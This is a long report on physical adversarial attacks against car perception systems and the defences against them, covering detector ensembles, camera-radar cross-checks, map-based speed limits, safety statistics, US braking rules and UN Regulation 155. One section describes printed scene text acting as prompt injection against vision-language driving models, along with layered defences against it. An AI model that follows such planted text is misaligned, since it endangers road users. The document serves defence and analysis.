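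The researchers put a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Between eight and four metres, the patch deceived the undefended detector in every frame. Over the whole approach, the patch's success rate against AdROD was 2.5%. AdROD did less well in recordings from an outside security challenge, with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, reducing the success rates of two patches from 76% to 31% and from 72% to 22%.

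Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, using digital patches. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers drawn while driving, yet the success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. A patch designed on ten sample detectors instead of two was less effective against the defence and much less effective against the undefended detector. This suggests that the search for a good patch was failing, so a better search might find a stronger one.

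Running all ten detectors on a small onboard computer reduced the speed from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A lighter version runs one detector and starts the others only when a tracked object disappears abruptly for three frames. In a simulator, neither version missed a stop at up to 35 km/h, but the lighter version occasionally missed one at 40 km/h because it had less time to detect that the sign had disappeared. AdROD is designed to counter attacks that hide objects and does not address false objects. The sign tests used only stop signs, so they did not cover misread numbers.

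### Agreement between sensors

Many cars already have radar as well as a camera for adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Tesla as an exception that relies on cameras alone. Lidar is much less common in driver assistance.

Two sensors help only if the software uses them independently. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data, simulating interference with one sensor at a time on recorded drives. Strong blurring of the camera image reduced one object detector's precision by about a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by less than 3%. Even the mildest vertical motion blur more than tripled the average error of one model that estimates distances.

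This happens because these models typically identify possible objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match. If interference makes the camera miss a car, the software may also discard the radar points for that car. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and switching over smoothly when one deteriorates.

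A real cross-check would detect objects separately with each sensor and compare the results. Radar can then reveal a vehicle hidden from the camera, or cast doubt on a false one that only the camera detects. An attacker who deceives both sensors at once would still defeat the check.

### Maps, time and limits on speed

Cars with built-in navigation often have stored speed limits, mainly to show a limit where there is no sign. Comparing the camera's reading with the map adds little cost and does not depend on how somebody altered the sign. The check fails where the map has no limit or an outdated one, and it is difficult at roadworks, where temporary signs are supposed to take precedence over the map.

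When the limit read from a sign differs from the mapped limit, the car can follow the lower one until the driver confirms the higher one. A taped sign then cannot by itself make the car speed up past the mapped limit. A false low limit can still slow the car down, so it should slow gradually instead of braking hard.

Checks over time are also common, since cars already track signs and some remember them. These checks help against a brief flash or a sign that suddenly vanishes, but not against tape that stays in place.

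A plausibility limit restricts how far one reading can change the car's speed. If the set speed can rise by no more than 20 mph without the driver's confirmation, a false reading can raise it from 35 mph to 55 but not to 85. The attacker can still do harm, but less, because a car has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy at 55 mph as at 35, and almost six times as much at 85. The limit needs only software. Manufacturers rarely publish their limits, so outsiders can't easily tell which cars have them.

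### Falling back safely

When the checks disagree, the car can warn the driver, refuse to speed up, slow down gently or switch the feature off. Many production cars already warn the driver and disable some features when dirt, ice or low sun blocks the camera. Manufacturers could extend the same response to suspected tampering.

*AD2* (2026) describes a detector, tested in a driving simulator, for sound or electromagnetic signals that disturb a camera. Interference in only some frames made the simulated vehicles drive much worse. The researchers suggest switching to a backup safe mode when the detector finds interference, but have not tested this. They assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

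An attacker can trigger a fallback on purpose, so the fallback must be safe. Stopping in a motorway lane would give the attacker a new way to cause a crash. With driver assistance, a sudden switch-off is also risky because the driver may not be paying attention. Warning the driver and then slowing gradually gives them time to take over. Tests in ordinary driving can measure how often the fallback is triggered without an attack.

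### Separating scene text from instructions

A vision-language model that influences driving needs a different kind of protection because it can follow a printed sentence as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car cannot require signs to be authenticated, because on a public road it has no fixed list of people to trust. Removing all text from the model's input would not work either, because a road worker may hold up a handwritten sign that the car should obey.

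Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, split the task into three model calls. The first lists all text and symbols in the scene without acting on them. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and labels them helpful or misleading. The third plans the action after being told to follow or disregard the scene text.

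The main test used an image-editing assistant, with 250 cases in which the picture contained either a legitimate notice or a misleading instruction. With GPT-4o and plain text, the defence reduced the share of misleading instructions the assistant followed from 7.8% to 1.1%, and raised the share of legitimate notices it followed from 55.9% to 99.0%. A filter that removed all embedded text blocked every misleading instruction, but also every legitimate notice.

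Driving was only a case study with edited street scenes. The system ignored a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT" and stopped for a road-closed sign, but a few examples are not enough to estimate a success rate. Making three calls in a row also adds delay. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to deceive two separate stages, but they did not test text designed to do so. Another weakness is that the first call copies the attacker's words into the input of the second. If the second call labels them as helpful, the planner follows the sign instead of the user's instruction.

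In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective filter for smart glasses. It reads the text in a scene, scores how suspicious each piece is and blurs only the high-risk ones. They report fewer successful attacks with little harm to normal tasks, but they did not test it in cars.

Until somebody tests these methods on the road, a carmaker could let scene text make the car more cautious but never less. A printed "road closed" sign could then stop the car, but a printed "proceed" sign could not make it ignore a pedestrian that the ordinary detector has found. This rule would also limit the harm if the model misjudged a sign, although an attacker could still use a printed sign to stop the car.

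### Choosing for the taped sign

The best first defence against a taped speed-limit sign is to require the driver's confirmation before the car exceeds the mapped limit. Where the map has no limit, the car should ask the driver before it speeds up based on a sign alone. Cars with navigation already have most of the necessary parts, and the protection does not depend on predicting which markings will deceive the camera.

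The risk formula also supports this choice. If engineers don't count on the driver to brake, the tape attack has the maximum risk of 5. Better training might reduce its feasibility to low (F = 1), but the risk would still be 3. If the car displays the false limit without speeding up, the impact could be negligible (I = 0), which would reduce the risk to 1 however easy the attack is. That rating assumes the driver does not confirm the false limit out of habit.

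Developers should still add taped and stickered signs to the training data, since this has no downside on the road and reduces false readings on the display. Masking is harder to justify for speed-limit signs because it can hide the digits the car has to read. Patch screening is also a poor choice because plain tape hardly looks like the patches it is meant to find.

### Choosing for an interfered-with camera

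If a pulsing lamp makes half the frames almost black, the most important defence is to detect quickly that the image is unreliable, because better training cannot restore what the camera failed to record. Developers can build on existing checks for a dirty or blocked camera to detect sudden changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness. Tape or a scratch on the lens may distort the image more steadily, so the software should also compare the camera's distance estimates with the radar's over a longer period.

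The car should then stop relying on the camera and keep a separate radar function that can follow the vehicle ahead and brake for it. Radar cannot replace the camera for detecting lane markings, so the lane-centring system has to warn the driver and hand back the steering while the car slows gently. A car with only cameras can compare any overlapping views, but it has less to fall back on when interference affects the main forward view. Its manufacturer should therefore set a lower threshold for warning the driver.

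## Checking what defences do to ordinary driving

Most of the signs a car passes have not been tampered with, so a defence that makes the car slightly worse at reading those signs could cause more errors than it prevents. A defence that mistakes shadows for attacks could also make the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers therefore have to test a defence in ordinary driving as well as under attack.

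### The claimed trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They compared standard accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs a model labels correctly, with robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the worst change within a set limit. In their experiments with full training sets, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy, and training against a stronger attacker lowered it further.

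Their explanation uses an artificial task. A model has to work out a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from one strong clue and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, the strong clue is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is little better than a guess, but averaging the weak clues cancels out most of their errors. If η is at least 3/√d, the average alone gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so a model trained only for standard accuracy will rely on it.

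An attacker who can shift each clue by 2η moves the mean of every weak clue from ηy to −ηy, and they all now point to the wrong label. The strong clue barely changes, because η is small. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most:

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. This is because an attacked input with a correct strong clue looks just like an unaltered input of the opposite label with a wrong one, so the classifier gives both the same answer and can be right about only one. Unaltered inputs with a wrong strong clue make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% errors overall gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Those make up 95% of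 attacked inputs, which gives the limit of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack. The conflict is part of the task, so more data would not remove it. In the experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, when there were few training images, but the benefit turned into a loss as the training set grew.

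### Whether the trade-off applies to road signs

The proof assumes that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be a counterexample. Road signs have distinctive shapes, colours and large numerals so that drivers can read them at a glance. If the clues that an attacker cannot easily change were right 99.9% of the time, the same formula would allow a classifier to be 99.9% accurate with or without an attack, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would affect only the last tenth of a percentage point. But a network may have learned to use clues that an attacker can easily change, and training it to ignore them can make it less accurate.

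Tape on a speed limit sign doesn't fit the artificial task well. The tape alters the numeral, which is the strong clue, so ignoring weak clues would not help a model read the sign.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only in the conditions where the developers collected their data. For example, a model might learn that 35 mph signs usually stand in front of houses. The paper proposes relying on causal features, which remain predictive when conditions change. This is a sensible aim, but developers still need a way to make a network find those features in camera images.

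Another reply is that developers may have too little data. A 2020 paper by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, cited in *Robust Alignment* (2026), showed that adversarial training can increase ordinary errors even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, and that extra unlabelled data could reduce the problem. Yan and Yin also describe a training method that uses unlabelled data to improve robustness. This is promising for carmakers, which can collect unlabelled road images from their fleets much more cheaply than they can label them.

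### What newer measurements found

How much accuracy a model loses on ordinary images depends heavily on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that work out where a camera is by matching its picture to stored images. After three rounds of training, plain adversarial training reduced the share of correct first matches on ordinary images by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points, while a newer method, ARAFT, reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4.

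The researchers then compared how robust each method could be while losing no more than 5 points of ordinary accuracy. ARAFT reached 47.3% correct first matches under attack on one model and 55.3% on the other. No version of plain adversarial training stayed within that limit. It became slightly more robust than ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points on one model and 13.0 on the other. A carmaker should therefore decide how much ordinary accuracy it can give up before it compares defences. Otherwise it may choose the method with the highest robust score even if that method is unfit for the road.

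Some defences lose little accuracy but need much more computing. On COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, Wu and colleagues found that the always-on version of AdROD, their randomised group of detectors, was about as accurate as the undefended detector and more accurate than adversarially trained ones. A filter called LGS added only about 10% to the computing time, but it distorted the whole image and made detection less accurate. Everyday photographs are a limited test for a car, which has to detect pedestrians at night and in rain.

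Average scores can hide dangerous errors. For emergency braking, it would be worse for a patch filter such as PAD to remove a few people from the image than for the detector to misplace many boxes around parked cars.

### Errors under attack and errors in noise

The trade-off concerns clean images, but a car's camera also produces blurred, noisy and foggy ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and errors under attack have a common cause.

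They treat every possible image as a point in space. The images that a model gets wrong form a region, and an attacker looks for the point in that region closest to the original image. If the region has a flat boundary, the distance to that point is:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

σ is the strength of random noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the model gets 1% of copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In a small image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away, because 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. The attacker therefore needs a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise.

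Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues measured several and found distances close to those the formula predicts. They also use a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, at least half of all the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Developers who want to move errors further away than that have to reduce the error rate in noise.

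If the two kinds of error share a cause, a remedy for one should help with the other, and to some extent it did. Adversarial training made models more accurate on noisy and blurred images, and training on noisy images made them moderately more resistant to attack. But both kinds of training made models less accurate in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. In another test, training on noise raised average accuracy across many kinds of corruption from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowered it in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. This matters for cars because drivers encounter fog far more often than stickers computed to fool a model.

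Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences on noisy images as a quick check. Several published defences that later failed against stronger attacks had not improved accuracy on these images. However, a defence can fail this check and still work. One adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy images.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) qualify the idea that ordinary and adversarial errors have a common cause. They used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. When they approximated unlimited training data, ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could naturally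 produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors resembled ordinary ones.

These results are weaker evidence about stickers, because Ford and colleagues studied small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a sticker makes a large change to a small area. A developer who trains a sign reader on noisy images still needs to test it on signs altered with tape.

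### When one remedy serves both purposes

Checks against radar or a map can help with camera errors of any cause, such as mud, a pulsing lamp, a faded sign or a taped sign.

How the software combines the sensors determines which errors it reduces. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 1% of real obstacles and each report a false obstacle in 0.1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent.

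| Rule for braking | Real obstacles missed | Clear scenes with false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| Brake only if both detect it | About 2% | 0.0001% |

If a car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it is protected against hiding attacks, but an attacker can cause false braking by deceiving just one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree protects against appearing attacks, but an attacker can then prevent braking by hiding an obstacle from one of them. A carmaker could compromise by having the car warn the driver and brake gently when one sensor detects an obstacle, and brake hard only when both do. The car would still respond less strongly to a pedestrian whom one sensor had missed. Heavy snow can affect both sensors at once, so real results would be less favourable than those in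 the table.

Training on corrupted data may help with ordinary failures but do little against an attacker. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained lidar detectors on equal numbers of clean frames and artificially corrupted copies. Accuracy under corruption improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and type of object. The exception was a pedestrian detector whose already very low score fell from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. However, someone aiming a laser at the sensor can adapt to the detector, which random corruption does not do.

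Developers can test for physical attacks and natural disturbances together using *Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of simulated driving scenarios that includes both. Snow seriously reduced a camera detector's accuracy in every scenario, while bad weather and other disturbances had varying effects on a lidar detector. A defence that improves a detector's performance under attack but worsens it in snow needs more work.

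### False alarms across a fleet

A tampering detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that one million cars each read 30 signs a day and that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine signs. That makes about 30,000 false alarms a day. If attackers have altered the signs in 1,000 of the readings and the detector catches 90% of them, there are also 900 real alarms:

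900 / (900 + 30,000) ≈ 3%

About 97% of the alarms are therefore false, and with only ten attacked readings a day, more than 99.9% would be false. For half the alarms to be real in the original example, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.003%.

Whether 30,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on how the car responds. Each car has one about every 33 days. If the car only keeps the previous speed limit and asks the driver to confirm the new one, most drivers will put up with that. If it brakes hard, and one in every 10,000 of these events leads to a crash, the defence causes three crashes a day.

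A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms but only 1% of the false ones, 810 real and 300 false alarms remain, so 73% are real, but the system now misses 190 attacks instead of 100. The improvement will be smaller if the same worn signs confuse both checks.

Alarms from many cars at the same sign are more informative than an alarm from one. A manufacturer could collect them and have a person look at the pictures to identify signs that have been tampered with or need replacing.

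### Braking for nothing

US investigations of unintended braking show how ordinary perception errors affect drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator, spent more than four years investigating "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. These cars slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more capable assistance feature was on, although drivers saw nothing in the way. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports about 25,900 incidents but no crashes or injuries.

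Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of Tesla's data matched its change in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. That fits the argument for a second sensor, but it doesn't establish that removing the radar caused the braking. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and by 2025 reports had fallen to 19 a year. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect.

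Unintended emergency braking in Hondas may have been more harmful. In April 2024, NHTSA moved its investigation of about three million vehicles, including Accords and CR-Vs, to a more detailed stage. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, the regulator had received 2,876 complaints and reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. On 24 July 2026, Honda announced a software update for some 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. In its notice to dealers, *Product Update* (2026), the company attributed possible unexpected deceleration to software programming issues.

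A separate NHTSA investigation, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reported incidents, three crashes and eight injuries.

Failing to brake is also dangerous. NHTSA estimated that its new emergency-braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) note in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A defence that prevents false braking by making the system slower to respond to a real pedestrian could therefore do more harm than good.

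### The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) deals with both errors by requiring new light vehicles to brake for vehicles and pedestrians and limiting braking when there is no danger. The rule's text, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains two false-activation tests, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in the road. In the other, it passes between two stationary test vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

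In either test, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 5.5 mph per second) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. The typical Tesla reports describe average decelerations between roughly 0.15 g and 0.9 g, so many of these events would exceed the limit in a test.

False braking might well not occur in either test, because the test conditions are much simpler than an ordinary road. The surface is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog, low sun directly ahead, or bridge or sign over the lane. The trucking magazine Land Line reported in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) that truck drivers have complained of false braking caused by an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. A car could pass both tests and still brake unnecessarily in those places.

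The tests also provide little evidence about a defence against tampering. A detector that mistakes advertisements for adversarial patches will raise no false alarms on a track without advertisements. Before such a detector controls the brakes, the manufacturer should run it silently in ordinary cars and record when it would have intervened.

One requirement in FMVSS 127 is more directly useful against tampering. The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including poor performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and alert the driver if it finds one. This applies whether mud or tape covers the sensor, though tape that distorts the view without blocking it could be harder to detect.

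Most manufacturers must comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 date applies until NHTSA adopts a final rule, despite that title. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. It also reports that current systems have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light.

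The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. The group's president had said the rule would frustrate drivers without really improving safety. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the proposed extension an unnecessary delay that endangers road users.

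### How often attacks and ordinary failures happen

There appears to be no publicly confirmed crash in which an outsider deceived a driver-assistance system by altering a sign, a lane marking or a sensor. The known cases are demonstrations by researchers. There are far more reports of ordinary failures.

| Event | Reports | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking, Tesla Model 3 and Y | About 25,900 | 0 |
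| Unintended emergency braking, Honda models including the Accord and CR-V, to April 2024 | 2,876 complaints | 47, possibly related |
| Unintended emergency braking, Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 |
| Deliberate deception of driver assistance by an outsider | No confirmed public case | No confirmed public case |

These counts depend on how willing people are to report as well as on what happens. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage. Most drivers who experience brief false braking probably never report it.

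Crude interference with driverless cars has happened. In 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, which stopped until someone removed the cones. This tampering required no knowledge of the software, and it worked because the cars had no driver to get out and remove the cones. The protests show that some people will interfere with automated cars when it is easy and they have a motive, but they don't show how many would try to make a car crash.

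The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they do not have to report a misread sign that causes no crash. A driver whose car brakes for a projected image may see only a clear road. The attacker can switch off the projector or peel off the tape before anyone investigates.

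Crash recorders are of limited help because US rules require them to record data such as speed and braking, but not the camera images that might show a sticker. NHTSA has adopted a requirement for longer and more detailed pre-crash records, but in the Federal Register (2025) it proposed phasing this in between September 2028 and September 2031. Manufacturers may hold more data from their own cars, but outsiders usually cannot examine it.

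The lack of reports is evidence against very frequent attacks. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of n attacks would be 0.99ⁿ. This is about 37% for 100 attacks and 5% for 300, so thousands of attacks would be very unlikely to go entirely unreported. With a 0.1% chance of discovery, however, there would still be a 37% probability of hearing about none of 1,000 attacks. Nobody knows the true chance, but carmakers could raise it by saving a few camera frames whenever a sign doesn't match the map or the car brakes for an obstacle that only one sensor detects.

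## Getting a vehicle approved under UN Regulation No. 155

In the European Union and many other markets, a company cannot sell a new car model until an authority has certified that the model meets the regulations. This certification, called type approval, covers the model as a whole, so the authority does not inspect each car. Many of the regulations come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. One of them, UN Regulation No. 155, covers cyber security, and 58 members were applying it by June 2023.

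The EU has applied UN Regulation No. 155 to new models since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The agency describes the regulation as audit-based, unlike conventional vehicle rules. Its staff assess documents and interview people at the manufacturer as well as inspecting a car.

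### A certificate for the company and an approval for the car

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the set of processes it uses to find and treat cyber risks. The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires these processes to cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of the type is still in use. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

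The second part is approval of the vehicle type, for which the manufacturer needs a valid certificate. Vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronics and external interfaces.

A company that makes only the camera cannot apply for approval. The carmaker has to identify the risks its suppliers bring, and pass security requirements on to them, for instance in a contract. The United Kingdom has proposed separate approvals for components, and the UN's cyber security group was still discussing the idea in September 2026.

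### From risk assessment to refusal

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must identify the critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, for which it can use a TARA. The assessment must consider all the threats in Part A of the regulation's Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C for things outside it, such as servers. The manufacturer must use the listed mitigations that are relevant to its risks, and find another if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

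A manufacturer does not have to act on every threat it considers. The Italian transport ministry's own assessment criteria, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), allow a manufacturer to rate an Annex 5 threat as "not relevant" or its risk as negligible, and to argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation.

The manufacturer then tests its security measures. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it described. These tests cover a sample of the measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer's TARA rated high. Whether anyone tests the car with a taped speed limit sign may therefore depend on how the TARA rated that risk.

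The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out any of the Annex 5 threats, failed to protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, or did too little testing. It must also refuse if it lacks the information to judge. Leaving out a threat that is not in Annex 5 leads to refusal only if the authority considers that threat relevant.

After approval, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including in cars already on the road. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its mitigations still work. If a threat needs a response, the manufacturer has to mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not specify in days or months. This monitoring should pick up published demonstrations such as McAfee's.

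The vehicle must also support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. If someone had altered a road sign with tape, this analysis would require a saved picture of the sign as well as the car's speed data.

These duties last as long as the cars do, but it is less clear who can enforce them. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Germany asked the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends. Germany also raised the problem of a manufacturer that has gone out of business. Old perception software could then stay on the road with nobody responsible for updating it.

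### What Annex 5 has to offer on sensors

Most of Annex 5 deals with servers, messages, software updates and stored data. Two entries in its list of threats mention sensors, and neither fits an altered sign well.

Item 32.1 falls under physical manipulation of systems. One of its examples is manipulating "the information collected by a sensor", such as by using a magnet on the Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. This type of sensor responds to magnetic fields, so a nearby magnet can falsify its measurement without anyone breaking into the electronics.

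The mitigation for item 32.1 is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which might mean a sealed housing around the gearbox sensor. Preventing access does nothing against a sticker on a sign, because the attacker needs no access to the car. The table of mitigations also describes item 32.1 more narrowly than the list of threats does. It mentions unauthorised hardware added to the vehicle but omits the magnet, so the drafters probably did not have falsified measurements in mind when they chose the mitigation.

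Item 16.3, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", could cover any sensor or only sensors that communicate by short-range radio. The heading above it is about connectivity, which favours the narrower reading. The broader reading would include aiming a laser at a lidar or a pulsing lamp at a camera. But the mitigation is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, and dazzling a camera with a lamp doesn't involve remote access.

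The most useful idea for countering tampering is in Table B5, where UNECE suggests that "correlating the data from different sources of information" could mitigate data manipulation attacks on sensors. Comparing a camera's speed limit reading with a map applies this principle. However, UNECE offers correlation only as a possible mitigation, and for threats such as evading monitoring systems and falsifying a vehicle's mileage or speed.

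| Manipulation | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | Does the mitigation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet on a gearbox sensor | 32.1 | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Yes, if it keeps the magnet away |
| Tape over a camera or lidar | 32.1 | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Only if the car can detect the tape |
| Laser or pulsing lamp aimed at a sensor | 16.3, on a wide reading | Security controls for systems with remote access | Hardly |
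| Tape or a sticker on a road sign | 32.1, on a wide reading | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No |

The manufacturer still has to act when the table is a poor match for the threat. If item 32.1 covers the altered sign, the listed mitigation is insufficient and it has to find a better one, such as checking the reading against a map or limiting how far one reading can raise the car's speed.

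### Whether an altered sign is covered

The argument that the regulation does not cover altered road signs starts with the definition of cyber security. UNECE defines it as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Reading signs is a function, but tape on a sign does not threaten any component, because the camera and the chip behind it still work perfectly. ISO/SAE 21434 has a broader definition that also includes threats to functions, so a company could include altered signs in its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under the standard and still argue that the regulation does not require it.

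On this view, the words "any other relevant risk" don't widen the regulation's scope, because a risk must still be relevant to cyber security as the regulation defines it. The examples in item 32.1 also all involve the vehicle's own hardware.

The magnet example is the best argument for the other side. The magnet leaves the gearbox sensor in working order but changes the magnetic field around it, so the sensor accurately measures a falsified field, just as a camera accurately records a falsified sign. If the magnet is a cyber threat to an electronic component, it is hard to see why the tape on the sign is not. The magnet is on the vehicle and the tape is beside the road, but the regulation does not make distance from the vehicle a condition. It defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit.

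Two smaller points support the view that the regulation covers physical tampering. The list of possible attack impacts in Annex 5 begins with effects on the safe operation of the vehicle. UNECE also gives three examples of standards in a footnote on the expertise that authorities need, and one of them is the forerunner of ISO 21448. Assessors who know that standard should be familiar with the weaknesses of sensors that are working properly, though this doesn't make those weaknesses a cyber security matter.

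The wider reading seems better, because it is hard to explain why the magnet is in the annex under the narrow one. Tape over a lens is easier to count as covered than tape on a sign, since it physically manipulates the vehicle's own sensor. But the definition would support an authority that accepted the narrow reading for signs.

The regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the narrow reading. A company must protect the vehicle against any risk it identifies in its assessment, and failure to do so is a ground for refusing approval. A company that treats altered signs as outside the definition does not take on this duty. An authority could remove this advantage by asking every applicant how its cars respond to altered signs.

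### The Interpretation Document and the 2026 amendments

The Italian ministry drafted its criteria in light of the 2022 version of UNECE's Interpretation Document, which is meant to help authorities apply the regulation consistently. The ministry asks manufacturers to consider "all probable sources of risk", including dependencies outside the vehicle, and suggests using threat-sharing platforms and lessons from earlier vulnerabilities. A roadside sign is such a dependency for a car that reads its speed limit from it, and McAfee's use of tape exposed one of those earlier vulnerabilities. The criteria therefore support the wider reading, but they fall well short of a rule about altered signs.

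Later changes have dealt with other subjects. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a 2023 amendment explaining that an authority may recognise a management-system certificate from another country. In 2024, UNECE aligned the document with the regulation's extension to motorcycles and similar vehicles.

The 2026 amendment adds a Part C on vehicles converted by a second company. It explains when a conversion needs a new approval, for example because the company has added electronic systems or connected equipment in an unsuitable way. GRVA adopted the text in September 2026, and the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is due to consider it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). GRVA also adopted a draft supplement to the regulation itself, which would require the same authority to issue the manufacturer's certificate and approve the vehicle.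 The proposal followed a report from Germany of problems in a case where two authorities had shared the work.

None of this addresses manipulated road scenes, and the UN's cyber security group has not treated AI as a separate subject either. In May 2023, the group's British co-chair said its terms of reference did not mention AI because the group had identified no AI-specific work to deliver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* (2023).

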